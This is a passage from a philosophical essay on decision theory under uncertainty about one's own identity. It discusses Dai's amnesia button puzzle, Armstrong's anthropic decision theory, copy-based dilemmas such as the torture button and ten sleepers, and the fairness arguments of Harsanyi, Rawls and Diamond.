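and pressing 1 twice at −$18, so she presses 1. These are the totals from counting copies round by round, divided by 100. If she instead identifies with whoever has her memories once the drug wears off, she will have the winnings of either Alice or Bob. Pressing 2 twice leaves both at $0, so she presses 2.

So one consistent form of self-interest favors pressing 1 twice, but it is a strange one. When Alice takes over the cluster, the money Bob lost there is still his loss, so a presser who cares about her bank balance has no reason to follow the machine.

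Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters in survival. He imagined surgeons transplanting each half of your brain into a different body, so that two people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, because they are two people, but this seems not nearly as bad as dying. Parfit concluded that you should care about psychological continuity, which can connect you to more than one later person.

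If 99 Bobs have run identically and the experimenter keeps only one, that Bob remembers exactly what the others would have remembered. On Parfit's view, he continues all 99 equally well, and none of them has reason to regard the switch as death. Mallah's presser can therefore stop worrying that she will probably die, and care instead about what Alice and Bob have at the end. But Parfit's claim doesn't settle how much the 99 Bobs matter while they are all running.

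### The value of an identical copy

A month before Dai posted his puzzle, Levy asked what happens if someone makes N copies of a person, keeps them identical by controlling their surroundings, and then kills them. He left open whether the copying increases the person's measure and whether the killing ends N lives. Zuboff (1990) had described a similar case, in which a scientist gives two brains exactly the same stimulation. It seems natural to say that their experiences are exactly alike but belong to two different subjects.

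Dai returned to the question in *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*. Suppose Omega tells you that you and all other humans live in a simulation. One hundred identical copies of it are running in step on separate machines, and the organization that maintains them is almost out of money. You may choose what it does:

- Option A: it shuts down 99 copies and keeps one running until the universe ends.
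- Option B: it bets its remaining money, with a 1% chance of winning enough to keep all 100 copies. If it loses, it shuts them all down.

On average, one copy survives under either option, so you should be indifferent if every copy adds the same value. Dai preferred A and guessed that most people would too. The intuition behind this preference, which he called "identical copy immortality," is that losing some copies matters little as long as one lives on. He saw that this conflicts with forms of utilitarianism that value each individual separately and add up the results, but he had no theory to replace them. He also admitted that the intuition doesn't fully extend to copies of us in other quantum branches, because if it did, we would hardly mind dying in this one.

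A commenter suggested that people choose A out of caution, because they prefer a certain gain to a 1% chance of a gain a hundred times larger. But if this caution works like caution about money, the first copy must be worth more than the hundredth, which is the point in dispute.

Another commenter supposed that someone else is already running 50 more copies, which will certainly continue. Choosing A is then no longer needed to ensure that a copy survives, so indifference between A and B seems more reasonable. If a large enough reality always contains such copies, the commenter argued, we should be indifferent in the original case too. Dai thought the intuition might apply only to copies fairly close to each other. One later reader preferred B from the start and thought it nobler for all the copies to take the gamble together than to agree to the certain death of 99.

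We can give each extra copy some value, but less than the first. Let v be the value of 99 identical Bobs, with one Bob or one Alice worth 1. In the single round, button 1 is better only if v is above 19. If value rises with the square root of the number of copies, v is about 9.95, and an impartial presser still chooses button 2. One commenter on Dai's essay argued for such a discount by saying that if you had to eliminate eight minds from nine identical Bobs and one Alice, all with equally good lives, you would surely eliminate eight Bobs.

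This shows that a spare Bob adds less than the only Alice, but harm to a spare Bob could still matter just as much. Another commenter cited the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who found it farfetched that torturing someone could be less wrong because an exact copy of the resulting brain state exists elsewhere. The commenter who brought up the Bobs disagreed, because two synchronized copies seemed to be one individual in two places. Someone who shares Bostrom's reaction can choose A in Dai's case and still count Bob's losses 99 times.

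Giving every copy of an uploaded mind its own vote and full moral weight would also create a practical problem, because anyone with enough hardware could multiply both. A commenter therefore proposed that copies share the single vote and moral weight of the person they came from. Under that rule, the experimenter can't make Bob's money matter more by buying machines.

### Armstrong's linked decisions

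Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory avoids choosing a self-locating credence and asks how the choosers value each other. It rests on three assumptions:

1. A chooser can commit her later selves to a decision, unless they forget the commitment or have different preferences.
2. The history of a problem doesn't matter. If two problems have the same choosers, options, consequences and probabilities, the choosers should act alike in both.
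3. If two problems allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination has the same utility for every chooser, the choosers should again act alike in both.

Armstrong needs the last assumption only for selfish choosers. A causal decision theorist might reject it because it counts only combinations where the copies decide alike, although neither copy's decision causes the other's. Armstrong replies that she would still want other people, including her own later copies, to follow it.

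Armstrong calls a restriction on the decisions that two choosers can jointly reach a "linking". A linking is self-confirming if it becomes true when both choosers believe it. Identical copies who share a belief will reason from it in the same way and decide alike, so a belief that they will decide alike comes true and a belief that they will decide differently turns out false. A follower of Armstrong's theory accepts a self-confirming linking with anyone who would do the same. She then maximizes expected utility given that linking, using only the probabilities that an outsider would assign to each possible world.

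The theory also covers people who differ, such as Alice and Bob. Suppose two people whose choices have a common cause are considering a coupon that costs up to £1, and each has an independent 50% chance of valuing it at five pence more than its face value. They can rely on deciding alike at prices where the five pence makes no difference, but perhaps not at others. Armstrong presents this extension as useful rather than as the one correct theory, because people who differ may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating.

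### What the coupon is worth

Armstrong's main example is the ticket from Sleeping Beauty's bets, a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He asks what Beauty will pay for it if she regards her Monday and Tuesday selves as two people. If she wants the highest total for them, she counts both coupons on tails and pays up to 2/3 of a pound, the same limit as under the best policy for those bets. If she wants the highest average, a price of x pounds has an expected value of

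½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

so she buys only up to 1/2. A Beauty who cares about some cause, and not about anyone's welfare, also pays up to 2/3, because both awakenings contribute to the same cause.

The average depends on whom she includes in it. If she also cares about n bystanders, the coupon's gain on tails is 2(1 − x)/(n + 2) and its loss on heads is x/(n + 1), so the most she will pay is (2n + 2)/(3n + 4). This is 50 pence with no bystanders and about 65 pence with ten, and it approaches 67 pence as n grows. The self-sampling assumption has a similar problem, since its probabilities change with the reference class. Armstrong suggests that choosing this class is much like choosing whom to care about.

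For selfish choosers, he uses a version in which nobody exists beforehand. On heads, the experimenter creates either Beauty or an otherwise identical woman called Snow White, with equal probability, and on tails he creates both. A physically selfish Beauty cares only about her own body, so she assigns no value to a world that contains only Snow White. A psychologically selfish Beauty cares about whichever woman exists on heads, because that woman is psychologically the same as her, but only about herself on tails. The utilities from Beauty's side are:

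| | Chance | Total | Average | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | −x | −x | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 2 − 2x | 1 − x | 1 − x | 1 − x |
| Highest price | | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |

The physically selfish Beauty's expected utility is always half that of the Beauty who wants the highest total, so she buys at the same prices. The psychologically selfish Beauty has the same utilities as the one who wants the highest average. Armstrong concludes, much as Mallah does, that we should start from what someone prefers and derive a useful concept of identity from that. He also thinks selfishness is unstable, because those who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so.

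His theory gives a clear answer in Dai's two-round game. If Alice and Bob link their decisions, pressing 2 both times is better for each of them, so they do it whether they care about the total, the average or only themselves. In the single round, caring about the total or the average also leads to the same choice, because the number of people is fixed. By both standards, pressing 2 is better if they count persons and pressing 1 is better if they count copies.

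The selfish single round is harder. Beauty and Snow White have symmetric prospects, so a price that suits one suits the other. Armstrong notes that identical choosers who follow identical strategies can't expect to gain at each other's expense. But Alice gains at Bob's expense when they both press button 2, because pressing it affects them differently. There is also only one possible world, so the presser can't use an outsider's probabilities to weigh Alice's $10 against Bob's loss.

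### Disputes over credence and disputes over values

Armstrong argues that people who seem to disagree about self-locating credences may really disagree about how much copies should value each other. Dai had suggested something similar in an exchange with Yudkowsky (2003). He imagined a faulty computer that prints a binary digit of pi and gets it wrong in 1% of the branches of the multiverse. You see a 0 and must guess the true digit. An egoist can say there is a 99% chance it is 0. Someone who cares about people in every branch can instead note that guessing the printed digit rewards 99% of them. Dai found it interesting that probabilities "must work differently" for the two types of people.

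Armstrong tests his claim on a puzzle by Bostrom in which the universe contains either a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher" uses self-indication to conclude that the larger universe is almost certainly real, and offers to bet on it at a trillion trillion to one. Suppose the small universe contains one philosopher like him and the large one contains a trillion trillion. If he wants to maximize the total winnings of all the philosophers, the bet is reasonable, because every philosopher in the large universe would win. If he is selfish, Armstrong says, he should bet at even odds, since he can win only once.

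The second answer holds only for psychological selfishness. A physically selfish philosopher, like the physically selfish Beauty, accepts the long odds because he disregards small universes that contain some other philosopher, and his own body is far more likely to exist in the large one. Accepting the extreme bet therefore doesn't require concern for others.

The doomsday argument is that humanity will probably die out soon, since under self-sampling we are more likely to be among the people alive now if few people ever live. Armstrong describes someone who doesn't believe this but would bet as if she did. She wants the highest average welfare and can choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event happens. If that probability is one half and survival would multiply the number of people by ten, the second coupon is worth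 5.5 times as much to her, because a pound raises the average more when it is divided among fewer people.

These examples show that we can't infer a credence from a bet without knowing what the bettor cares about, but they don't show that the credence is just a kind of concern. A causal thirder and an evidential halfer can both want the highest total and pay the same price for the coupon, so their remaining disagreement can't be about values. Armstrong could answer that this disagreement makes no difference to what they do, and that betting arguments, which are among the best reasons for having probabilities at all, don't favor either side.

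This answer doesn't help a selfish presser in the single round. She says she wants the money to go to the one person whose experiences will follow from hers, and doesn't care about the other. Those are all her values, but she still needs a credence in being Bob to compare 10 − 20q with −9. To treat that credence as a measure of how much she cares about Bob, we would have to deny, as Mallah did, that she can want what she says she wants.

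## When the people who share a choice have opposed interests

In the single round of Dai's puzzle, the presser doesn't know whether they are Alice or Bob. Alice does better if everyone presses button 2, and Bob does better if everyone presses button 1. To study this conflict separately from the uncertainty about identity, we need a chooser who knows who they are. Dai described one in a comment on LessWrong.

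### The torture button

An experimenter is about to copy you once and label the two people A and B at random. A then gets a button. If A presses it, the experimenter tortures A. If A doesn't press it, the experimenter tortures B for longer. Dai didn't say how long the torture would last, so suppose A would suffer for one hour and B for two.

Before the copying, you would want A to press. If you think you have an even chance of becoming either person, you expect half an hour of torture on average if A presses and an hour if she refuses. But once A knows she is A, she knows that pressing will bring her an hour of torture and refusing none. If she goes by the experiences she expects to have, she refuses.

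If A cares only about herself, CDT and EDT both support her refusal. Pressing gives her no evidence about what anyone else will do, and Armstrong's method of linking decisions doesn't change this, because B has no decision to link to hers. Under UDT, she should press if the utility function she had before the copying counted both people's pain.

Dai thought an ideally rational A would press, though he admitted that a copy of a real person probably wouldn't. If A refused, she would violate a preference she held before the copying, when she already knew everything that would happen except which label she would get. Dai argued that to be consistent over time, A must mind either copy's torture equally, so the fact that she would feel the pain herself can't be a reason to refuse.

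He offered this as a more general argument against relying on anticipated experience. The discussion began with a law that lets you make 99 copies of yourself but leaves your property to the original. If a technician makes the copies one at a time and tells each its number, you seem to have a 50% chance of still being the original after every step, so your chance of keeping your property is 0.5 to the power of 99. If the technician makes them all at once, your chance is 1%, although the same hundred people exist at the end. Several commenters attributed this discrepancy to faulty arithmetic, but with the torture button, the conflict remains even if everyone accepts the odds.

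One reply to Dai's argument is that copying changes what people want. Another commenter pointed out that we form many of our preferences in terms of our own future experience, and that after copying, "my future experience" no longer refers to just one person. Each copy inherits the habit of protecting "me" and applies it to a different body. If so, A's disagreement with her earlier self resembles a disagreement between two people, who can want different things without either being irrational. The commenter concluded only that humans aren't built to choose rationally in such cases, and did not defend A's refusal.

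Believing in bodily continuity doesn't remove the conflict either. Another participant in the discussion held that you can't wake up as your copy, who is a new mind with false memories. A person who accepts this and cares only about her own body still wants A to press if nobody can tell the copy from the original. Since the labels are random, pressing gives the original an even chance of one hour of torture, and refusing gives her an even chance of two hours. But if A turns out to be the copy, she isn't being inconsistent when she refuses, because on this view she was never the person who wanted A to press.

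Slepnev later gave a milder example, in which someone makes two copies of you and asks one to pay $10 so that the other can have a million. He thought paying was obviously right, because you would have committed to it beforehand. But many people would pay $10 to give a stranger a million, so kindness could explain the answer just as well as consistency could. We can separate these explanations by shortening B's torture in the torture button case to 61 minutes. Before the copying, the person would still want A to press, but few people would accept an hour of torture to spare a stranger 61 minutes of it.

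Even if A should press, it doesn't follow that she must mind B's pain as much as her own. A follower of Meacham's theory would press because her earlier preferences favored that plan, but she could still dread the result and fear her own pain more than B's.

### The Evil Genie

In a 2018 puzzle by Chris Leong, another writer on LessWrong, a person's interests conflict with those of copies who exist only if she makes a certain choice. A genie offers a selfish person a choice between a perfect life and being pelted with eggs. A perfect predictor has already foreseen her answer. If she is going to ask for the perfect life, a great many copies of her already exist and hear the same offer, but the wish will make them miserable.

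If she asks for the eggs, there are no copies, so she knows that she is the original and could have had the perfect life. If she asks for the perfect life, she is almost certainly a copy and wishes she had asked for the eggs. Suppose the perfect life is worth 100, the eggs −1 and the misery −100, and there would be 999 copies. Once she has decided to ask for the perfect life, she expects

0.001 × 100 − 0.999 × 100 = −99.8.

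She will regret either choice, so we have to ask whose welfare the policy should serve. The original does best by asking for the perfect life, because only she gets it. If the copies' misery counts as much as the original's happiness, the eggs are far better.

In the discussion that followed, Leong used another case to test whether UDT can say which people count. A hundred people are in separate rooms, and the person in room 1 chooses for everyone. A predictor foresees the choice and paints the rooms accordingly:

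| Choice made in room 1 | Person in room 1 | Each of the other 99 | Red rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | −10 | only room 1 |
| B | 50 | 0 | only room 1 |
| C | −1,000 | −1,000 | all |

Suppose you find yourself in a red room and care only about people who might be in your position. If A and B are the only options, you must be in room 1, so you choose A. Adding option C, which nobody would take, can change your answer, because there is then a policy under which all hundred people see red. If that is enough to make them count, A is worth 100 − 990, or −890, and you should choose B instead.

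Slepnev replied that you should settle how much you care about the others before comparing the options. If you give each of them a weight of w relative to yourself, A is worth 100 − 990w and B is worth 50. B is better when w is above about 5%, whether or not C is available. UDT can work with any value of w but doesn't specify one.

Leong next supposed that C would also turn the others into exact copies of you, replacing their memories, and that you care only about exact copies. Slepnev thought you should then choose A, because C amounts to making many copies and harming them. Leong took this to mean that a person can count under one option and not under another, even though she exists under both.

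### Ten sleepers

Slepnev then produced a similar conflict without copies, predictions or amnesia. Ten selfish people go to sleep. The organizer wakes one at random and offers two buttons. Button 1 gives that person a mild electric shock and ends the experiment. Button 2 gives that person a candy bar, after which the organizer wakes the other nine in separate rooms and offers them the same two buttons. For these nine, button 1 does nothing and button 2 gives a shock. Everyone knows the rules beforehand and values a shock at −1 and a candy bar at +1.

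If everyone's policy is to press 1, one person gets a shock and nine sleep through the experiment, so each person's expected value beforehand is −0.1. If everyone's policy is to press 2, one person gets candy and nine get shocks, so it is −0.8. Slepnev concluded that a follower of UDT should press 1, although she may regret it when she realizes nobody else got a choice.

An evidential decision theorist who updates on being awake reaches the opposite answer if she expects the others to do as she does. If everyone presses 1, only the first person chooses, so she must be that person and will get −1. If everyone presses 2, all ten choose, and she has one chance in ten of being first, so she expects 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and presses 2. She leaves out the people who would sleep through the experiment unharmed if everyone pressed 1, and before the experiment she was nine times as likely to be one of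 them as to be first.

Leong objected that ten ordinary people may not choose alike, so pressing 1 doesn't prove that you are the first. Slepnev agreed, and compared the game to a prisoner's dilemma. If you know that the others will press 1, pressing 2 raises your expected payoff from −0.1 to +0.1, because you get candy instead of a shock if you are first, and nobody wakes you if you aren't. It doesn't hurt the others, who press 1 when the organizer wakes them and feel nothing.

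The harm comes when more people do the same. Suppose everyone presses 2 with probability s:

1. The first person gets candy with probability s and a shock otherwise, which is worth s − (1 − s), or 2s − 1.
2. Each of the other nine wakes with probability s and then presses 2 with probability s, so each loses s² on average.
3. The total is 2s − 1 − 9s², and each person's share is −0.1 + 0.2s − 0.9s².

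The share is highest at s = 1/9, where it is about −0.089. But someone who expects the others to press 2 with probability s can choose a different probability, r, for herself. Her expected payoff is then

−0.1 + r(0.2 − 0.9s).

She should always press 2 if s is below 2/9 and always press 1 if s is above 2/9. At s = 2/9 she has no reason to prefer either button, so this is the only Nash equilibrium in which all ten people follow the same policy. It is worth −0.1 to each person, the same as if everyone always pressed 1.

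The equilibrium probability is twice the best one because a person choosing for herself ignores half of the loss from raising it. When everyone raises s a little, you become more likely to press 2 after someone else has woken you, and the others become more likely to wake you. Each effect lowers your expected payoff by 0.9s times the increase. If you change only your own policy, you bear only the first loss, and the other people bear the second.

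The self-locating credence works properly here, but a person who acts on it has reason to depart from the best policy, s = 1/9. If the others press 2 with probability 1/9, a person who wakes up is equally likely to be first or one of the later nine. Button 2 is then worth 0 to her and button 1 is worth −1/2, so she presses 2. The absent-minded driver had no such reason to depart from his best plan, because he received the payoff from his choices at both junctions. If all ten people cared about the total, s = 1/9 would be an equilibrium, by Slepnev's result for players who share a utility function.

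Slepnev's comparison with a prisoner's dilemma is only partly right. In that game, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but a sleeper does better by pressing 2 only if few of the others press it. In this respect her game is closer to Chicken, where two drivers race toward each other and each wants to keep straight if the other swerves.

Because the ten people remember their names, they can do better than s = 1/9. Before going to sleep, they can draw lots for two people who will press 2, while everyone else agrees to press 1. If one of the two wakes first, her candy cancels the shock that the other will get. If anyone else wakes first, the only result is one shock. The expected total is therefore −0.8, or −0.08 for each person before the draw. No one gains by breaking the agreement. Either of the two would lose 0.1 by pressing 1, and anyone else would gain nothing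 by pressing 2, because her better payoff if she wakes first is offset by the risk that one of the two wakes her.

Game theorists call this a correlated equilibrium, since each player acts on a shared random signal. A commenter on *UDT as a Nash Equilibrium* cites Robert Aumann's argument that we should expect individually rational players to reach correlated equilibria. But Alice and Bob can't use this solution, because it relies on a list of names and they have forgotten theirs.

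### No common earlier self

A person who might become A or B can plan for both. The ten sleepers were always separate people, but they have the same prospects beforehand and would all vote for the same policy. Alice and Bob, by contrast, were strangers with different prospects before the amnesia, and nobody had a stake in how both of them did.

In a single round, Alice would have planned for everyone to press 2, which is $19 better for her, and Bob would have planned for everyone to press 1, which is $1 better for him. A presser who wants to carry out her earlier self's plan doesn't know whose plan that was. If she weighs the two by her credence q in being Bob, the advantage of button 2 is

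19 × (1 − q) − 1 × q = 19 − 20q.

This equals the difference between the values she originally calculated for the two buttons, so she still has to rely on the credence even if she tries to be consistent with an earlier self. Over two rounds, Alice's and Bob's favorite plans still conflict, because Alice would have wanted everyone to press 2 and then 1, and Bob would have wanted 1 and then 2. But both would have preferred pressing 2 both times to pressing 1 both times, so a presser can rule out pressing 1 both times without knowing whose plan she is carrying out.

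If Alice and Bob could meet before the amnesia, a side payment would settle the single round. Suppose Alice promises Bob p dollars if he presses 2. Pressing 2 then costs him 10 − p dollars and pressing 1 still costs him $9, so he does better with button 2 if p is above 1. Alice is $19 better off pressing 2 whatever Bob does. Any payment above $1 therefore makes button 2 better for both people, so neither needs a value for q to decide. The experimenter only has to include the promise in the instructions, so that both people know about it while they have amnesia.

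If they would otherwise both have pressed 1, Alice gains from the deal as long as she pays less than $19. A payment of $10 splits the gain equally and leaves each of them with $0. If they would have pressed 2 anyway, she has no reason to offer anything. Bob would pay at most $1 to change the policy, and she would want at least $19. They would therefore still press 2, and Bob would lose $10.

Dai's volunteers don't know each other and make no such deal. They can still ask what they would have agreed to if neither had known which of them she would be, but any answer depends on a moral argument about fairness rather than a plan either of them ever had.

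### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Mallah had a simpler explanation for the two-round game. If the pressers are selfish, he wrote, they are effectively playing a prisoner's dilemma in which Bob moves first and Alice second. We can get this game from Dai's by supposing that in each round the person with the greater measure picks the button for both people. Bob then picks in round one and Alice in round two:

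| | Alice picks 1 in round 2 | Alice picks 2 in round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bob picks 1 in round 1 | Alice −$18, Bob −$18 | Alice −$19, Bob +$1 |
| Bob picks 2 in round 1 | Alice +$1, Bob −$19 | Alice $0, Bob $0 |

This is an exact prisoner's dilemma. Each player is $1 better off picking 1 whatever the other does, but each ends up $18 worse off if both pick 1 than if both pick 2. It also matches how a presser with a credence of 0.99 reasons, since in each round she follows the favorite plan of the person she thinks she is.

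But Bob doesn't control Alice's button. When Alice presses 1 in round one, she loses $19 compared with pressing 2, and Bob gains nothing. This differs from the prisoner's dilemma, where a prisoner who defects helps himself.

Alice and Bob differ from two prisoners, who can still both defect when they know who they are. If Alice and Bob had their memories back, each would press 2 in the round where it pays them and 1 in the other, and would finish with $10 − $9, or $1. Both would do better than under any policy they can share while they have amnesia. With amnesia, each loses $18 because they have to share a button and, in each round, nearly all the weight goes to the person who gains by pressing 1. Self-interest alone doesn't explain this loss, since neither can gain by hurting the other.

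Mallah supported his reading with a game in which the two people have equal measure and intact memories. Each can either hurt herself a little, or hurt herself a lot and help the other person by that same large amount. If the small harm is $9 and the large one is $10, they each lose $9 when both choose the small harm and break even when both choose the large one. He is right that this is a prisoner's dilemma and that nobody would find the bad result paradoxical. But each person's choice in this game changes how much money the other gets, which no button in Dai's puzzle does.

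He added that selfish players would both press 1 only if they didn't expect to deal with each other again or get a bad reputation. We can calculate how likely another round must be if, as in the table, one person picks for both. Suppose that after every round there is a probability d of another round with the roles swapped. Both players pick 2 until somebody picks 1, and then pick 1 forever. Whoever is picking now gives up $1 by choosing 2, but has a probability d of gaining $19 in the next round. Keeping to the arrangement is worthwhile if 19d is at least 1, so a 5.3% chance of another round is enough. The players have to remember the earlier choices, but not their names. If they know that the second round is the last, a selfish Alice picks 1 in it, and Bob, who expects this, picks 1 in the first.

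Even on this reading, the single round isn't a prisoner's dilemma, because Bob would give up $1 so that Alice could have $19 more, and she couldn't return the favor.

### Whether selfish preferences are stable

In 2023, Dai listed the problems that he thought UDT had uncovered but not solved. One was that indexical preferences are not reflectively consistent, meaning that someone who has them and can change her own values has a reason to do so. In the torture button case, a person who cares about "me" can foresee before the copying that A will take "me" to mean only A and refuse to press. She would prefer that both of her successors care equally about A and B. Dai thought that UDT avoids this problem only by assuming it away. Its utility function ranks whole histories of the world and has no place for "me", but people do seem to have indexical preferences.

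She would change her values so that A cares about B, because both will continue her own life, but this gives her no reason to make either of them care about strangers. If Alice could rewrite her values before the amnesia, she would make her later self care about Alice, and Bob would make his later self care about Bob. The instability of selfishness therefore doesn't give Alice and Bob a common aim.

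Impersonal preferences can also be unstable if the person who has them updates on evidence, a possibility one commenter raised. Removing "me" from the chooser's values therefore removes only one source of inconsistency. In Psy-Kosh's problem, the deciders all want the same thing for the charity, but updating still leads them to abandon the plan they would have made before updating.

Another commenter tried to keep a stable form of selfishness by giving priority to the original. Anyone unsure whether she is the original or a copy would follow the original's interests. In the torture button case, if A couldn't tell which she was, she would press, because the original would then risk one hour of torture instead of two. If she could tell, she would press only if she was the copy. The rule is consistent, since someone who cared only about the original would have chosen the same policies before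 the copying. But when A can tell, the copy suffers every time, and under the rule she has to accept this for somebody else's sake. The rule also doesn't apply to Alice and Bob, since neither is a copy of the other.

In a third reply, a commenter compared selfishness between copies to hyperbolic discounting, a kind of impatience that makes people reverse their plans. Someone might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but when the 30 days are up, take the $100 immediately rather than wait another day for $110. The commenter regarded both cases as conflicts between versions of one person, which a rational person should settle by negotiating with herself. Negotiating is easier for the impatient person, because her later self will get the extra $10. Once the labels are known, B has nothing to offer A in return for an hour of torture, so they would have to agree before the copying.

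Someone in the same discussion proposed an imaginary substitute for the earlier self that strangers lack. In it, you have just woken up, and a sealed envelope in front of you describes what you want. Before opening it, you could commit to cooperating with everyone else who ever wakes up in this position and understands the choice. The commenter thought this would raise total utility, and so the expected utility of each person who made the commitment.

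The amnesia puts Alice and Bob in nearly this situation, since neither knows whose money she wants. But before a presser can work out her expected utility, she has to decide how likely the envelope is to say "Bob". If she thinks the probability is one half, committing to button 2 is better. If she uses Bob's measure and sets it at 0.99, button 1 is again better in the single round. Dai instead doubted that people who cooperate because they reason alike care about each other. He thought they would still exploit one another whenever they could do so without bad consequences.

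He also described a population in which a selfish follower of CDT has no reason to switch to UDT. Most people follow UDT and a few follow CDT, and they meet in random pairs to play a single prisoner's dilemma, without knowing each other's theory. If e is the proportion who follow CDT and the payoffs are those in the table above, UDT followers cooperate by picking 2 and average −19e dollars. CDT followers pick 1 and average (1 − e) × 1 + e × (−18) = 1 − 19e dollars. Whatever e is, they are a dollar ahead, like the lone sleeper who presses 2.

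One reply attributed this to the size of the groups. Suppose there are two groups, and each can coordinate but cares only about its own members. When a whole group switches from 1 to 2, its members gain $18 each time they meet one another and lose $1 each time they meet an outsider. Switching therefore benefits a group only if it makes up more than 1/19 of the population, and a smaller group does better by defecting. Dai answered that the advantage doesn't work in reverse. A few UDT followers among many CDT followers would gain nothing from being in the minority, because the majority would defect anyway.

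The commenter who made the comparison with hyperbolic discounting has since sketched a theory of bargaining for such conflicts. Each player starts by demanding the best result she could get, then gradually lowers her demand until some group of players can guarantee what its members are asking for. The sketch is unfinished, and the commenter withdrew some early claims about it. In Dai's two-round game, Alice and Bob would each start by demanding $1. No shared policy can give them both $1, but if each lowers the demand to $0, pressing 2 both times satisfies them.

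In the single round, Alice starts by demanding $10 and Bob starts by demanding −$9. If we ignore policies that toss a coin, Alice's demand has to fall by $19 before she accepts button 1, while Bob's has to fall by only $1 before he accepts button 2. If their demands fall at the same speed, Bob accepts button 2 first, so they press it. They press button 1 only if Alice's demand falls more than 19 times as fast as Bob's.

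The speeds depend partly on each player's prior probabilities, and Dai said he would find the theory unsatisfying if these were arbitrary. The theory's proposer thinks some arbitrariness is unavoidable. In a game of Chicken against a rock that can only go straight, any sensible driver swerves. But if two drivers follow the same ideal theory and it always gives a unique answer, they must have equal prospects against each other, so neither can count on going straight. The rock therefore does better against a follower of the ideal theory than another follower would.

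## Whether spreading outcomes over people is like taking a risk

Neither Alice nor Bob ever had a plan that settles what to do in the single round, but we can still ask whether button 2 is fair to Bob. If neither knew which of the two they would be, each would take the gamble of button 2. Someone might argue that Bob therefore has no complaint when he loses. The economist John Harsanyi built a theory of morality on a similar argument.

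### An equal chance of being anyone

In the 1950s, Harsanyi asked how someone would rank possible societies if she cared only about herself but had an equal chance of being each person in them. He had her imagine living with each person's tastes as well as in that person's circumstances, so that she could compare their utilities. If there are n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, her expected utility is

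(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

which is the average utility. She would therefore choose the society with the highest average, and Harsanyi concluded that anyone who wants to be impartial should do the same.

A button presser with amnesia is actually in the position that Harsanyi imagined for his chooser. She wants money only for herself, knows what Alice and Bob will each get, and has a credence of one half that she is Alice and one half that she is Bob. Her expected payoff is 0 from button 2 and −9 from button 1, which are also the average amounts that Alice and Bob receive.

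The match holds only if she gives equal credence to being each person. Harsanyi gave his chooser equal chances because he wanted her to be impartial, whereas the presser has to follow her evidence. If 99 machines make her 99% sure that she is Bob, the average she maximizes gives Bob 99 times as much weight as Alice, even though she still doesn't know her name.

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls also imagined people choosing without knowing who they would be, behind a "veil of ignorance". He agreed that they would maximize average utility if they assumed an equal chance of being each person, but he denied that they have grounds for that assumption. Since they can't say how likely each position is, and the choice will shape their whole lives, he thought they should make the worst position as good as possible. Weatherson objected to Elga's even split on similar grounds.

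Measured in dollars, Rawls's rule favors button 1 in the single round, because it leaves the worse-off person with −$9 instead of −$10. Over two rounds the rule favors button 2, which leaves nobody below $0. Rawls meant his rule for the basic institutions of a society, not for small bets. Applied to social and economic inequalities, it is his "difference principle". *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson 2018) argues that people behind the veil would not adopt it.

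Buchak takes a position between these two in *Taking risks behind the veil of ignorance* (2017). Her chooser may be cautious in the way her risk-weighted theory allows, and she argues from this that the interests of worse-off people matter more. With the function R(p) = p², the worse of two equally likely outcomes gets a weight of 3/4 and the better one 1/4. Bob's dollars then count three times as much as Alice's, well short of the 19 times needed to favor button 1.

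Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, objects to the whole method. Suppose someone imposes a heavy burden on you to bring small benefits to many people who are much better off. When you complain, they reply that you would have agreed to this if you'd had an equal chance of being anyone. Parfit thinks this reply isn't good enough, because you were asking whether the act was wrong, and a self-interested choice made in ignorance doesn't settle that. He prefers the approach of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks which principles nobody could reasonably reject when they know their own situation and everyone else's.

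One way to apply Scanlon's test is to compare complaints. If everyone presses 2, Bob can complain that he lost $1 more than he had to. If everyone presses 1, Alice can make the same complaint about $19. Her complaint is larger, so the test favors button 2 without using anyone's probability of being anyone else. But this test can disagree with Harsanyi's when many more people gain than lose. Suppose a policy gives a thousand people $1 each and costs Bob $500. It is a good gamble for someone with an equal chance of being each person, but Bob's complaint against it is about $500, while each person who gains could complain about only $1 without it.

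### A fair chance

In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond raised a different problem for Harsanyi. Suppose two people equally want a good that can't be divided. You can give it to the first person or toss a coin. One person gets the good either way, so the average utility is the same and Harsanyi's chooser is indifferent. Diamond thought the toss was better, because it gives the second person a fair chance.

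This preference appears to violate the independence axiom. If it makes no difference which person gets the good, the toss is a gamble between two equally good outcomes, so it can't be better than both. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Egalitarianism and the Separateness of Persons*, avoid the conflict by describing the outcomes more fully, as the philosopher John Broome had proposed. Losing a fair toss is a different outcome from being passed over without one, even if it leaves the person equally well off, because the loser of the toss had a chance of winning.

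The philosopher David Wasserman denies that the chance has value in itself. He thinks a lottery only ensures, and shows, that nobody is playing favorites. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey separate the two views with a case in which a stranger whom everybody knows to be unbiased can treat two children who are going blind. One treatment would leave the first child with a utility of 1 and the second with 0.65. The other would leave one child, picked by chance, with 0.95 and the other with 0.6. The gap between the children is 0.35 under both treatments. On Wasserman's view, there is no reason to choose the second treatment, since bias is not a danger and both the winner and the loser would be slightly worse off. If a fair chance matters in itself, there is some reason to choose the second treatment, though perhaps not enough.

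Bob had no such chance in Dai's puzzle. While he has amnesia, he may have a credence of one half that he is Alice, but he was never going to receive her $10. If the experimenter had tossed a coin to decide which volunteer would win money from button 2, Bob might have won. The two set-ups look alike to the presser, but only the coin toss gives Bob the kind of chance that Diamond valued.

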